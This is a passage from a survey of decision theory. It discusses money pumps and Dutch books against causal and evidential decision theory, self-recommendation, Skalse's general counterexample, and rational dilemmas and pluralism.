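A buyer who picked a box by tossing an unpredictable coin would make $0.50 on average. But CDT never requires the coin, because a mixed option can at most tie with the best pure one. The seller could also empty both boxes if the buyer tossed a coin. Tossing it would then cause a loss, so CDT would forbid it and recommend one of the boxes as before.

### An opt-out fee

A seller could try to make the loss certain by offering, after the sale, to cancel it for a small fee. The buyer would be tempted to accept, because anyone who has just chosen a box should think it is probably empty. But a buyer who foresaw the cancellation would have no reason to buy the box.

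Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore place the extra offer before the sale. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she lets the buyer pay $0.20 to cancel Tuesday's offer. The buyer knows all the rules but cannot commit on Monday to a choice for Tuesday.

On Monday, CDT treats Tuesday's purchase as an event to predict. The buyer expects to buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so CDT recommends paying the $0.20. The buyer is then certain to lose $0.20, although they could have declined both offers and lost nothing. Someone who followed EDT on Monday but expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay, so the sure loss comes from the purchase CDT would recommend on Tuesday.

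This differs from CDT's reversal in Newcomb's problem, which many philosophers tolerate and which a causalist might cite as a comparison. That reversal happens because the chooser loses their influence over the opaque box once the predictor has made the forecast. Here, the seller made her prediction before either choice, so no such loss occurs between Monday and Tuesday.

The forum post *Dutch-Booking CDT* describes another certain loss, although its author has since replaced the argument with a revised one. In its version of Death in Damascus, a traveller thinks that each city offers a 50% chance of survival. While choosing a city, the traveller may pay 1 for a bet that returns 3 if they survive. CDT values this bet at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5. After choosing, the traveller is sure that Death is in the same city, so they accept 0.5 in exchange for a promise to pay 3 if they survive. If they do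 survive, the two payments of 3 cancel out, so the traveller loses 0.5 whether they live or die. Foreseeing the second deal gives them no reason to refuse the first, because the second is available whether or not they accept the first.

A commenter objects that the method does not work whenever causal and conditional expectations differ. A side bet can make a previously bad option the best one, and taking it then no longer provides the same evidence as before.

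### The Frustrater and risk aversion

In Spencer and Wells's Frustrater problem, CDT recommends taking one of two boxes that hold $100 between them rather than an envelope with $40. If the prediction is right 90% of the time and the errors are evenly spread, someone who takes a box gets 0.05 × $100 + 0.05 × $50 = $7.50 on average. They miss out on most of the $40 but lose none of their own money, so the case is not a money pump. The Adversarial Offer has a similar structure, except that the safe option is to keep one's own dollar.

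Spencer and Wells add a case in which they think the chooser should take a causally dominated option. One of two boxes, black and white, holds $100, and the chooser opens a box by pressing its button with either hand. Using the right hand earns an extra $5. A predictor has put the $100 in the box it expects the chooser not to open, but it is 90% reliable about right-handed presses and only 50% reliable about left-handed ones. Choosers who use their right hand average 0.1 × $100 + $5 = $15, and those who use their left average $50. Causalists cannot explain this gap, as they do in Newcomb's problem, by saying that the predictor makes more money available to some choosers, because the total available is $105 whichever hand a chooser uses.

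Solomon thinks risk aversion explains the appeal of the Frustrater's envelope. Suppose a chooser follows Buchak's theory with r(p) = p², as Rhoda does, and assigns a probability of 0.5 to a forecast of the envelope and 0.25 to a forecast of each box. Each box is then worth (0.75² + 0.25²) × $50 = $31.25, so the chooser takes the envelope.

The advice still depends on what the chooser expects to do. If they were certain that the Frustrater had forecast the envelope, each box would be worth $50 and they would take one. Solomon calculates that with a 90% reliable forecast, if the chooser deliberates until they reach equilibrium, all three options tie and the chooser is about 85% likely to take the envelope. Solomon accepts that this makes the envelope permissible but not always required, and thinks only someone who relies on the conditional probabilities that causalists reject could insist that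 it always is.

Risk aversion also helps in a two-stage case from Spencer. The chooser can enter a room with $35 or a room where they will face the Frustrater. A risk-neutral follower of CDT expects to take a box in the second room and get very little, so they take the $35, even though the envelope in the second room would have given them $40 for certain. A chooser who expects to take the envelope goes to the second room.

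The Adversarial Offer is harder to escape in this way, because the seller can raise the prize. With r(p) = p², a 50% chance of a prize is worth a quarter of the prize. Suppose the seller is 90% accurate and puts $9 instead of $3 in each box that she predicts the buyer will not take. The buyer values at least one box at $2.25 or more, and pays $1 for it. The buyer collects 0.1 × $9 = $0.90 on average, and so loses $0.10. A seller who is right more than 75% of the time can therefore still exploit a buyer this cautious, whatever the buyer believes about the prediction.

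Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a change to CDT that does better. A buyer who has no idea what the seller predicted could use several probability assignments instead of one, and judge each option by the assignment on which it does worst. Box 1 is probably empty on one assignment and box 2 on another, so the buyer refuses both. The rule still recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more on every assignment. The drawback is that the buyer may refuse both of two complementary bets (one wins whenever the other loses), while many theorists have thought that a rational person should always accept at least one.

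### Paying to avoid free information

Followers of EDT can lose money by paying to remain ignorant. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells first considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the chooser may look inside the opaque box for free or pay a fee to choose without looking. As in Mary's open-box case, followers of EDT who look will want both boxes whatever they see. Looking therefore lowers their expected winnings from $900,000 to $101,000, and they would pay up to $799,000 to avoid it. But if the fee is small, they still end up richer than followers of CDT, so the case does not show that EDT makes people poorer.

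Wells then gives a case in which followers of EDT do end up poorer. A fair coin has determined whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. The chooser must take the box, either for free or by paying $3,000 for it. Paying is plainly foolish, since it is $3,000 worse in every state. But a predictor has forecast whether the chooser will pay, and has set a light as follows:

| | Forecast: take it for free | Forecast: pay |
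|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | On | On or off, by a coin toss |
| Bill in the box | On or off, by a coin toss | Off |

The chooser may look at the light for free or pay $2,000 not to see it. If the predictor is always right, EDT gives these values to the two ways of taking the box, leaving out the $2,000 fee:

| What the chooser has seen | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
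| Nothing | −$2,000 | $1,000 |
| The light is on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| The light is off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

Suppose the light is on. If the chooser pays for the box, the predictor will have forecast this and would have turned the light off if the box held the bill. The box must therefore hold the cheque, which leaves a gain of $3,000. If the chooser takes the box for free, the probability of the cheque is only 2/3, because the light is always on when the box holds the cheque and on half the time when it holds the bill. The expected value is 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000 ≈ $2,667. EDT therefore recommends paying when the light is on, and it also recommends paying when the light is off.

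A follower of EDT can work out in advance that if they look, they will pay for the box whatever the light shows, and they value that prospect at −$2,000. They therefore pay $2,000 not to look and then take the box for free, which gives them −$1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks, takes the box for free and averages $1,000. The follower of EDT still gains $4,000 half the time, so their loss is not certain, but in every state they end up $2,000 worse off than if they had taken the box without paying to avoid looking. Wells shows that the result still holds if the predictor is 99% reliable.

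Wells concludes that this poverty reflects bad decisions, because a fair coin gave everyone the same chance of the cheque. Ahmed disagrees in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*. He argues that Wells's description could fit four decision problems, and that EDT's followers do at least as well as CDT's in all of them. He also offers a case in which CDT's followers do worse with the same opportunities.

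Gallow points out that causalists cannot easily use Wells's argument. If paying needlessly refutes EDT in Wells's case, then the $60 fee in the Utility Cycle also refutes Minimal CDT, because a follower of EDT could take the same box without paying.

### Sleeping Beauty

A bookie can also exploit memory loss. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and they make sure she cannot remember an earlier awakening. "Halfers" think that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/2, and "thirders" think 1/3.

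Christopher Hitchcock devised a Dutch book against halfers. In a simple version, Beauty bets $15 on tails at even odds on Sunday, and $10 on heads at even odds each time she wakes. If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 and wins $10. If it lands tails, she wins $15 and loses $10 twice. She loses $5 either way, although as a halfer she considered each bet fair. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) reports Briggs's observation that the Dutch book works only if Beauty also follows CDT. Under EDT, she expects to make the same choice at every awakening, so she counts her loss if the coin landed tails as $20 and refuses to bet on heads. The paper defends the halfer position and argues that CDT is unsuitable for the problem.

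A bookie can Dutch book Beauty even if she follows EDT. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017), Conitzer constructs a scheme that uses rooms of different colours. The bookie needs to know only the colour of the room, which Beauty can also see, whereas some other Dutch books in this literature require the bookie to know what day it is, which Beauty does not. She accepts the bets even if she understands the whole scheme.

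### The binding defence

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that some predictable losses do not count against a decision theory, because only people who cannot bind themselves suffer them. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, explains this defence with their example of Satan's apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, each offer coming twice as fast as the last. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10.

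Accepting one more piece makes Eve better off whatever she does about the others, since a single piece cannot turn a finite number into an infinite one. She therefore accepts them all, gains 1, loses 10, and ends up 9 worse off than if she had refused every piece. If she could bind herself, she would commit to taking, say, the first hundred pieces and stopping.

Meacham objects that the ability to bind oneself adds options and so changes the decision problem. Good advice in the new problem does not excuse bad advice in the old one, just as the usefulness of omniscience does not excuse bad advice to people who lack it. Meacham accepts only a weaker principle, that a theory is not at fault for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding. This principle does not excuse CDT or EDT, because a theory could recommend that Eve do what she would have bound herself to do. Meacham calls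 such a theory committal decision theory and admits that it has odd consequences. For example, it would recommend that an alcoholic go to a bar on the basis of a plan not to drink, even if they expect to break the plan.

The binding defence would excuse a great deal. In one of Meacham's examples, the traveller who fears Death starts halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour from each, with five hours until nightfall. Each step towards one city makes Death seem more likely to be there, so under CDT the traveller keeps turning back and spends four hours wandering in the desert. Someone who could bind themselves would walk straight to one of the cities, so on this defence even the wandering would not count against CDT.

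Wells also objects that the inability to bind oneself cannot explain why followers of EDT do worse than followers of CDT in the case of the light, since neither group can bind itself.

In the Adversarial Offer, letting the buyer bind themselves on Monday also doesn't stop CDT from losing money. The seller has already made her prediction, so CDT values a commitment to buy one of the boxes at $0.50 or more. The buyer makes that commitment and loses $0.25 on average instead of $0.20 for certain. They would refuse the offer only if they could bind themselves before Sunday's prediction.

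Gallow's comparison with a tragedy of the commons is more modest, because Gallow accepts the loss and denies only that it shows irrationality. A variant from Oesterheld and Conitzer tests the comparison with two actual people. A wife decides on Monday whether to pay $0.20 to cancel an offer that her husband would otherwise face on Tuesday. They share a bank account, have the same beliefs and both follow CDT, so she pays. Unlike villagers who share a common, the couple have no competing interests, so it is hard to find a cause of their loss other than CDT.

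### Whether predictors can exploit everyone

In the Adversarial Offer, followers of CDT hand over money when they could have walked away. A defender of CDT might reply that a predictor can make the followers of any theory poor. This is true in the sense that someone could always reward people for following a different theory, but missing a reward is a different kind of loss from the one in the Adversarial Offer.

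EDT has no counterpart to the single-stage Adversarial Offer, because it recommends refusing any offer that loses money on average given that one accepts it. This does not settle the matter in EDT's favour, since a causalist can again object that judging choices by their average returns presupposes EDT. The two-day version is a bigger problem for the causalist, because paying $0.20 is worse than declining both offers whatever the seller predicted. The causalist then has to deny that a person's choices on different days should together form a sensible plan, and a defender of EDT who wants to excuse the $2,000 fee may need to deny this too.

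A seller profits from the Adversarial Offer, so she has a reason to set it up wherever followers of CDT are even slightly predictable. Newcomb's problem gives few people a reason to set it up, because they might have to pay out a million dollars. It is therefore reasonable to dismiss Newcomb's problem on the ground that such predictors are rare, but this is a weaker objection to the Adversarial Offer. The easiest target would be a deterministic computer program whose code the seller has, because she could run a copy to find out which box it will buy.

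## Theories that recommend themselves

The seller in the Adversarial Offer makes her prediction on Sunday. A follower of CDT who learned of her plans on Saturday would expect to lose $0.25 by continuing to follow CDT, and nothing by adopting a rule of refusing such offers. CDT recommends adopting the rule, because the change would come early enough to affect the prediction. CDT is therefore not self-recommending in this case, since it does not select itself when the choice is which decision theory to adopt.

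### Three versions of the condition

Skyrms raised the question of self-recommendation in 1982, and Meacham makes it precise. A comprehensive strategy specifies what to do in every decision problem, and a perspective is a set of probabilities and values. A theory is self-recommending from a perspective if the comprehensive strategies its followers carry out are among those it ranks highest from that perspective.

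A theory's failure to recommend itself is sometimes excusable. For example, someone who knows that a coin landed heads, but will forget this before they can bet on it, would do better with the rule "always bet on heads" than with any sensible theory. Meacham excludes such cases by considering only people who expect to learn rationally, keep the same values and follow the theory.

How demanding the condition is depends on which problems it covers:

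- **Every problem:** the theory ranks itself highest whatever problem the chooser is going to face.
- **The problems one expects:** the theory ranks itself highest on average, given how likely the chooser thinks each problem is.
- **The present choice:** the theory ranks itself highest as a way of making the one choice the chooser faces now.

Most theories recommend themselves for the present choice, because adopting a theory for one immediate choice amounts to picking the option it selects. A follower of CDT already facing Newcomb's boxes has no reason, under CDT, to switch theories.

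### CDT's advice before the prediction

The advice is different if the chooser can switch to another theory before the 90% reliable predictor examines them, because their theory then helps to cause the forecast. After the forecast, the theory can no longer affect p, the probability that the million is in the opaque box.

| | Value before the forecast | Value after the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt a rule of taking one box | 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 | $1,000,000 × p |
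| Keep following CDT | 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000 | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 |

Before the forecast, a follower of CDT would pay up to $799,000 to become a one-boxer, but afterwards they would pay up to $1,000 to avoid becoming one.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give an example without a predictor. Someone is about to copy a computer program that follows CDT, and the program will then play a Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Before the copying, CDT recommends changing the program so that it cooperates, because the copy will then cooperate too and each will get 2 instead of 1. After the copying, CDT treats the copy's choice as fixed. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting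 is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so CDT recommends leaving the program alone.

### The theory that CDT would adopt

According to Soares and Fallenstein, CDT recommends switching to a rule of always doing what would have been best by causal reasoning at the time of the switch. It does not recommend switching to EDT or FDT. A participant in a forum discussion of *Can you control the past* calls this theory by its common nickname, "Son-of-CDT", and points out that it still ignores correlations that existed before the switch.

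Suppose a chooser switches to a new decision rule on Tuesday and faces two Newcomb problems on Friday. The first predictor scanned the chooser's brain on Monday, and the second scanned it on Wednesday. The switch can affect the result of Wednesday's scan but not Monday's, so the new rule is to take both boxes from the first predictor and one box from the second. This holds even if the first predictor writes down its forecast on Thursday, provided it uses only Monday's scan.

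If the predictors are equally reliable, the chooser can expect $101,000 from the first and $900,000 from the second. To critics of CDT, the date of a scan seems a poor reason to treat the problems differently. A causalist will answer that it is a good reason, because the chooser could influence only one of the forecasts.

The same restriction can make CDT oppose a change that looks like an improvement. In Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail problem, a researcher has a copy of a wealthy program's original code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the program pays $100 million, but will release it only if the researcher can tell from the code that the program would pay. The program can now alter itself so that it would refuse to pay.

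The researcher's prediction is based on the old code, so CDT treats it as independent of this alteration. If the virus will be released anyway, refusing costs $50 million more than paying. A program certain it will be blackmailed would therefore spend up to $50 million to avoid the alteration. But the researcher could have worked out from the old code that the program would make the alteration, and would then not have blackmailed it.

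### Whether EDT and FDT do better

EDT recommends itself in the ordinary Newcomb problem because it favours one-boxing both before and after the forecast. It does not recommend itself when both boxes are transparent. As Meacham notes, people who follow EDT then take both boxes whatever they see, but before the forecast EDT prefers the strategy of taking one box whatever they see. With a 90% reliable predictor, that strategy is worth $900,000, while following EDT is worth $101,000. EDT also fails to recommend itself in Wells's case of the light if the chooser cannot avoid looking. It then values following EDT at −$2,000 and following a rule of taking the box for free at $1,000.

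Soares and Fallenstein think EDT is unstable for reasons similar to CDT's, but for EDT the timing depends on what the chooser has already learned. If Monday's predictor uses transparent boxes, a follower of EDT who has not yet seen them on Tuesday will still adopt one-boxing, because adopting it is evidence about what the scan revealed. Once they have seen the million, they no longer have this reason.

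FDT is meant to avoid both problems by recommending whatever its followers would have committed themselves to in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a blackmailer whose computer program will publish a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000. The blackmailer runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay, but there is a 0.09% chance that she wrongly predicts this of someone who would refuse. People who would pay always lose $1,000, while people who would refuse lose 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average. FDT therefore recommends refusing even after the demand arrives, so the victim has no reason under FDT to switch to CDT for this one choice.

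Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT is stable in this way "so far as we know", and only in fair problems, where the outcome depends solely on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. This is a conjecture, since they have neither a formal definition of fairness nor a general method for working out what would change if a decision function had a different output.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says it would be insane to accept ruin rather than pay a blackmailer a small sum. Schwarz also describes a person who is deciding whether to have a child, knowing that parenthood will make them miserable. The person thinks their father faced the same choice and followed FDT, and they would much rather exist in misery than not exist. If FDT recommended against having children, they would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having a child. This advice is good by FDT's own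 standard, but people in the same position who follow CDT have much better lives. Someone who doubts FDT's standard has no reason to be reassured that its advice meets it.

### Endorsement for the problems one expects

Few people expect to face Newcomb's problem, and a theory might recommend itself for the problems they do expect. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, proves that Savage's version of expected utility theory, where the states are independent of the options, recommends itself. In each problem, it picks an option with at least as high an expected value as any rival theory's pick, so its average expected value over all the problems is also at least as high, however likely each problem is.

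Pettigrew leaves open whether EDT and CDT recommend themselves in this sense. The proof assumes that a theory affects outcomes only through the options it selects, which is false if a predictor responds to the theory itself. But EDT and CDT agree with Savage's version in problems without such correlations, so someone who expects to face only those problems can use the proof to defend either theory.

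Buchak's risk-weighted theory fails to recommend itself even in ordinary problems. Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, imagine someone leaving instructions for a stockbroker without knowing which offers will arrive. Rhoda's coin game has the same structure. Before the toss, she would leave instructions to take the sure $30, but if she faced the choice herself after tails, she would gamble. Pettigrew and colleagues show that every violation of the independence axiom produces a case like this. They compare a theory with this flaw to David Lewis's example of a consumer magazine that recommends a rival and rates itself unacceptable.

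Passing this test is weak evidence for a theory. A theory that permits every option also permits following itself. Maximin recommends itself because any theory might face a problem where every option has the worst possible outcome, so no theory has a better worst case. A University of Oxford lecture handout describes an extremely risk-averse chooser whom a bookie can exploit with one sequence of bets. The chooser still prefers their own way of choosing overall, because of how it performs in another sequence they might face.

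### Skalse's construction

No theory does best in every problem if some problems punish people simply for following it. One might hope to exclude such problems as unfair and find a theory that does best in the rest. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, argues that this hope fails too. The construction starts with any theory, called XDT, that always permits at least one option:

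1. The chooser may take a transparent box holding $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both.
2. Someone works out whether XDT permits taking the opaque box in this very problem.
3. If it does, they leave the opaque box empty. If it does not, they put $2,000 inside.
4. The chooser knows all this.

| What XDT permits | Contents of the opaque box | Follower of XDT gets | Follower of a suitable rival gets |
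|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | Nothing | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | Nothing | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

If XDT permits only one box, the rival requires the other. If XDT permits both, the rival requires the transparent box, so its followers never do worse than XDT's and may do better. Adding an exception to XDT for this problem creates a new theory, for which one can construct another problem. The construction can also take the chooser's probabilities into account if XDT's advice depends on them.

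A follower of XDT who disobeyed it in this problem would get the larger prize, so the smaller prize is not a penalty for being a follower. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, the boxes hold the same amounts whoever is choosing, so a causalist can't explain the difference in winnings by saying that the rival theory's followers had more money available. The construction also doesn't require anyone to predict the chooser's behaviour.

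### When two decision problems are equivalent

A defender of XDT can still call the problem unfair, but needs a principle that excludes it. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of a particular FDT follower. They think one should compare that follower's result with that of a CDT follower who must act differently from a copy of themselves. But they admit they have no general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into a corresponding problem for another.

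Skalse finds another reply more promising, that followers of XDT and its rival do not face the same problem. Two decision situations might be equivalent in any of these senses:

- **Physically equivalent:** the options, states and outcomes are the same.
- **Experientially equivalent:** the choosers observe the same things before choosing.
- **Epistemically equivalent:** the choosers assign the same probability to every proposition.

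Suppose XDT permits only the transparent box. A person who is certain that they follow XDT should think that if they take the opaque box, XDT must permit it, and so the box is empty. Someone who follows the rival theory expects to find $2,000 in the opaque box. Their situations are physically and experientially equivalent, but not epistemically equivalent. If a fair comparison requires epistemic equivalence, the construction does not show that the rival outperforms XDT.

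Defenders of EDT who accept this reply cannot argue that EDT is better than CDT because its followers win more in Newcomb's problem. Followers of EDT and CDT who know which theory they follow can predict their own choices, so they have different beliefs about the opaque box. By the reply's standard, they therefore face different problems.

Skalse also considers the reply that XDT is right to recommend the transparent box, because its followers get $1,000 that way and would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. But the rival theory's followers surely aren't wrong to take $2,000, so the rational choice would depend on which theory one already follows. Skalse suspects that this amounts to treating the two problems as different.

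The construction has a further difficulty when XDT is CDT. If a follower could work out that CDT permits taking the opaque box, they would know that the box was empty, and CDT would then forbid taking it. If they could work out that CDT forbids taking it, they would know that the box held $2,000, and CDT would then require taking it. So CDT has no verdict here that its followers could know. FDT could avoid this loop by recommending the transparent box even to someone who knows that the opaque box holds $2,000, but that advice is hard to accept.

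### Hoang's theorem

Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, proves a related result using the chooser's beliefs about their own choice. "Counterfactual optimization" means choosing an option with the highest expected reward conditional on choosing it, as EDT recommends. Hoang shows that there is a problem with n options in which any chooser who gives every option positive probability must be at least 1 − 1/n confident that they will not counterfactually optimize.

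The proof uses n opaque boxes and a predictor who knows the chooser's data and starting beliefs, and so can calculate the chooser's option probabilities. Since these add up to 1, at least one box has a probability of 1/n or less. The predictor puts a prize in the first such box and leaves the others empty. For example, suppose there are ten boxes, and the chooser gives box 1 a probability of 30% and box 2 a probability of 5%. The predictor puts the prize in box 2. The chooser can do the same calculation and so knows where the prize is, but is still 95% confident of taking an empty box.

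The theorem implies that a follower of EDT cannot be more than 1/n confident that they will do what EDT recommends, much as nobody can know that they will maximise causal expected value in Death in Damascus. It does not prove that anyone will choose badly, because the chooser might still take box 2.

Hoang concludes that an algorithm may have the property of counterfactual optimization in some problems, but that no algorithm has it in all of them. The theorem does not apply to AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward, only because rewards in AIXI's framework cannot depend on the agent's uncertainty about its own choice.

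### Whether failing the test refutes a theory

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the correct decision theory to "endorse its own use". If a theory implies that people should abandon it as soon as possible, they credit it with revealing its own flaws but think it is a poor candidate for the correct account of rational choice. They also think it would be strange to have to hide decision theory textbooks from loved ones for fear that adopting the correct theory would leave them worse off.

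Pettigrew argues more formally that a self-undermining theory cannot be correct. A correct theory forbids exactly the options that are irrational, and a self-undermining theory forbids its own use, so if it were correct, using it would be irrational. But using a theory whose verdicts are all correct cannot be irrational, at least for someone able to work out what those verdicts are.

The weak point is the claim that using a correct theory can never be irrational. If a predictor will pay people $1,000,000 for being disposed to make a mistake, acquiring the disposition may be rational even though acting on it would still be a mistake. Schwarz similarly distinguishes what to choose from which agent an engineer should build. If someone were going to punish followers of FDT, the engineer should not build an agent that follows it, but that would not show that FDT gives bad advice. Some causalists,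 including Simon Burgess and Joyce, accept that CDT recommends its own replacement but deny that this makes it wrong.

The philosopher Derek Parfit drew a distinction that supports them. A theory is directly self-defeating if successfully following it makes people achieve the theory's own aims less well. A theory may instead advise people to acquire different beliefs or dispositions because these would serve its aims better. Parfit argued that such advice does not refute a theory. In one of his examples, a robber threatens a man's family to make him open a safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational so that threats no longer work on him. It is rational for him to take the drug, even though he then acts irrationally.

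CDT's advice before Newcomb's prediction is made fits this pattern, since a person who follows it then becomes a one-boxer and can expect $900,000. CDT is harder to defend in the two-day Adversarial Offer, where a person who follows it pays $0.20 when declining both offers would have cost nothing. This looks like direct self-defeat, unless the causalist denies that declining both was an available option.

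Another possible defence appeals to binding. Meacham points out that if people could bind themselves, EDT would recommend itself in the transparent boxes case, and CDT would do so in Satan's apple. But he rejects this defence, so he counts these failures against both theories. He does not treat them as refutations, since a theory with this fault might still be better overall than its rivals.

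## Incomplete rankings, dilemmas and restricted domains

Skalse's construction applies only to theories that always permit at least one option. Other theorems assume that a theory ranks all the options, or that it covers every problem one can describe. Dropping one of these assumptions blocks some of the proofs, but the resulting theory gives less guidance.

### Permissible options that do not tie

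Adding $1 to one of two equally good options makes it the better choice, but this doesn't hold for incomparable options, such as a career in law and a career in music. In *Indecisive Decision Theory*, Weatherson argues that a good theory should sometimes permit several options without ranking them as equally good.

This can seem right even for someone who cares only about money. Suppose an almost perfect predictor has put $100 in whichever of two boxes it expects the chooser to take, and nothing in the other. Someone then adds a $1 bonus for taking box A:

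| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Box A | $101 | $1 |
| Box B | $0 | $100 |

One argument for indecisiveness runs as follows:

1. Without the bonus, the boxes are alike, so if either is permissible, both are.
2. With the bonus, B is still permissible, because someone who has settled on B expects $100 from it and only $1 from A.
3. If the boxes had been equally good without the bonus, the bonus would have made A required.

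So both boxes are permissible without being equally good. The argument's weak point is premise 2, which EDT rejects because people who take A get $101 and people who take B get $100. That difference is only a dollar, but the same reasoning permits the worse option in Skyrms's nice demon problem, where the other option is certain to pay twice as much.

The case for allowing incomplete preferences doesn't rest only on these puzzles. Bales, Cohen and Handfield point out in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that such preferences are very common in everyday life, yet orthodox theory treats people who have them as irrational and gives them no advice.

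The usual objection to incomplete rankings is that they give too little guidance. Suppose a chooser ranks one option above another only if the first is at least as good by every criterion and better by at least one. This rule meets all of Arrow's conditions except completeness, but it gives no guidance whenever two criteria disagree, which is when people want it. Allowing incomplete rankings also doesn't make Briggs's two conditions compatible, because Pareto requires a definite preference in each version of the host's game.

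Attempts to get more guidance out of incomplete preferences run into new conflicts. Suppose a coin toss has decided which of two envelopes holds a law job offer and which holds a music job offer, and the left envelope also contains $1. Caspar Hare's Prospectism tells the chooser to compare the chances of each prize. The left envelope offers even chances of law plus $1 and music plus $1, which beats even chances of law and music, so Prospectism requires taking it. But law plus $1 is not better than music, and music plus $1 is not better than law, so the left envelope's contents are not better however the coin landed. Prospectism can therefore require an option that is not better than its alternatives in any state, which *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* describes as violating a dominance principle.

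### Problems with no rational option

Suppose someone may name any whole number and will receive that many happy days. Whatever number they name, a larger one would have been better, so a theory that forbids every option with a better alternative forbids them all. Philosophers who accept rational dilemmas think that in some problems every option is indeed forbidden.

With finitely many options, a complete and transitive ranking always has something at the top. A believer in dilemmas must then deny that there is such a ranking, or hold that the top option can still be irrational. Ratifiability is the most common reason for holding this. In an example from Schwarz, a predictor who is practically never wrong has filled two boxes:

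| | Forecast black | Forecast white |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | $2 | $1,000 |
| White box | $1,000,000 | $1 |

Someone who decides to take the white box should expect it to hold $1 and the black box to hold $1,000. Someone who decides to take the black box should expect it to hold $2 and the white box to hold a million, so neither choice is ratifiable. The boxes have equal causal expected values, about $999 each, when the chooser is about 99.9% sure of taking white, yet the box they take will almost certainly hold $1 or $2.

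If only ratifiable options are permissible, a chooser with coherent beliefs and desires who reasons flawlessly is bound to act irrationally here, merely because of what a predictor did yesterday. Many people find that unacceptable because they think nobody can be required to do the impossible. A defender of dilemmas can answer that the chooser can obey each prohibition, since taking white avoids black and vice versa, but can't obey both.

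That answer makes the view consistent, but the chooser still has to do something, and some irrational options are plainly worse than others. Naming a billion is more sensible than naming three. A theory of dilemmas therefore needs to rank the options it forbids. If the ranking has a top, telling the chooser to take the least irrational option is hard to distinguish from calling that option permissible. The case for a dilemma is much stronger when there is no top, as with the numbers.

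Staying undecided is an alternative to declaring a dilemma, but it is not always available. Schwarz's *Decision problems without equilibria* starts from the view that a chooser with no ratifiable option should be in a stable state of indecision, where no option is preferable to remaining undecided. Some problems have no such state. Schwarz is unsure what to say about them and wonders whether they are a reason to relax the ratifiability condition.

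### One standard of rational choice or several

Spencer avoids dilemmas by rejecting what he calls rational monism, the idea that one quantity always determines what is permissible. EDT and CDT are both monist, since under each theory people should maximise one fixed quantity in every problem. Under rational pluralism, the quantity that matters varies from problem to problem.

Spencer's argument against the usual kind of monism begins with a version of the black and white boxes case, where pointing to a box with the right hand earns an extra $5 but makes the chooser easier to predict. He thinks the left-handed options are permissible there, although the right-handed ones dominate them. If the black box is removed, pointing to the white box with the right hand dominates the only alternative, so Spencer thinks it is required. But if permissible options were those that scored highest on some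 quantity unaffected by the menu, the left-handed option would still score higher than the right-handed one. So no such quantity can give both verdicts, and property alpha, the menu condition discussed earlier, must be false. The argument works only for people who accept both verdicts. Orthodox causalists reject the first, and evidentialists reject the second.

Spencer proposes using the best quantity that can guide the chooser, rather than the same quantity in every decision. A quantity can guide the chooser only if the chooser has stable access to it, meaning that some option scores highest and would still score highest if taken. The best quantity is causal expected value. If it cannot guide the chooser, the chooser moves to a coarser version of CDT, in which the states describe less of the past, and continues to coarser versions as needed. In the coarsest version, the states describe nothing,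 and the result is EDT. EDT's values do not change with the probabilities of the options, so EDT can always guide the chooser, and at least one option is always permissible when there are finitely many.

In the Frustrater problem, states that include yesterday's prediction fix what is in each box, and no option passes the test. If the states stop just before the prediction, the contents are still open, and each box is worth almost nothing if the Frustrater is reliable. The $40 envelope is then the best option.

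The theory does not always fall back on EDT when CDT is unstable. In Spencer's Meta-Frustrater case, one of two minions has put $100 in the box it expected the chooser not to pick. One minion is 90% reliable and the other 50%. Earlier, a nearly perfect predictor had assigned the more reliable minion to choosers it expected to use their right hand. Using the right hand earns $5, as before.

| | Using the right hand | Using the left hand |
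|---|---|---|
| Facing the 50% reliable minion | 0.5 × $105 + 0.5 × $5 = $55 | 0.5 × $100 = $50 |
| Facing the 90% reliable minion | 0.1 × $105 + 0.9 × $5 = $15 | 0.1 × $100 = $10 |

Right-handed choosers average about $15 and left-handed ones about $50, so EDT recommends the left hand. Spencer recommends the right, because the minion is already in place and the right hand is worth $5 more whichever minion it is. If the minions had made their predictions first, however, his theory would recommend the left hand. Spencer isn't sure this last verdict is wrong, but suggests that coarsening the states differently might avoid it.

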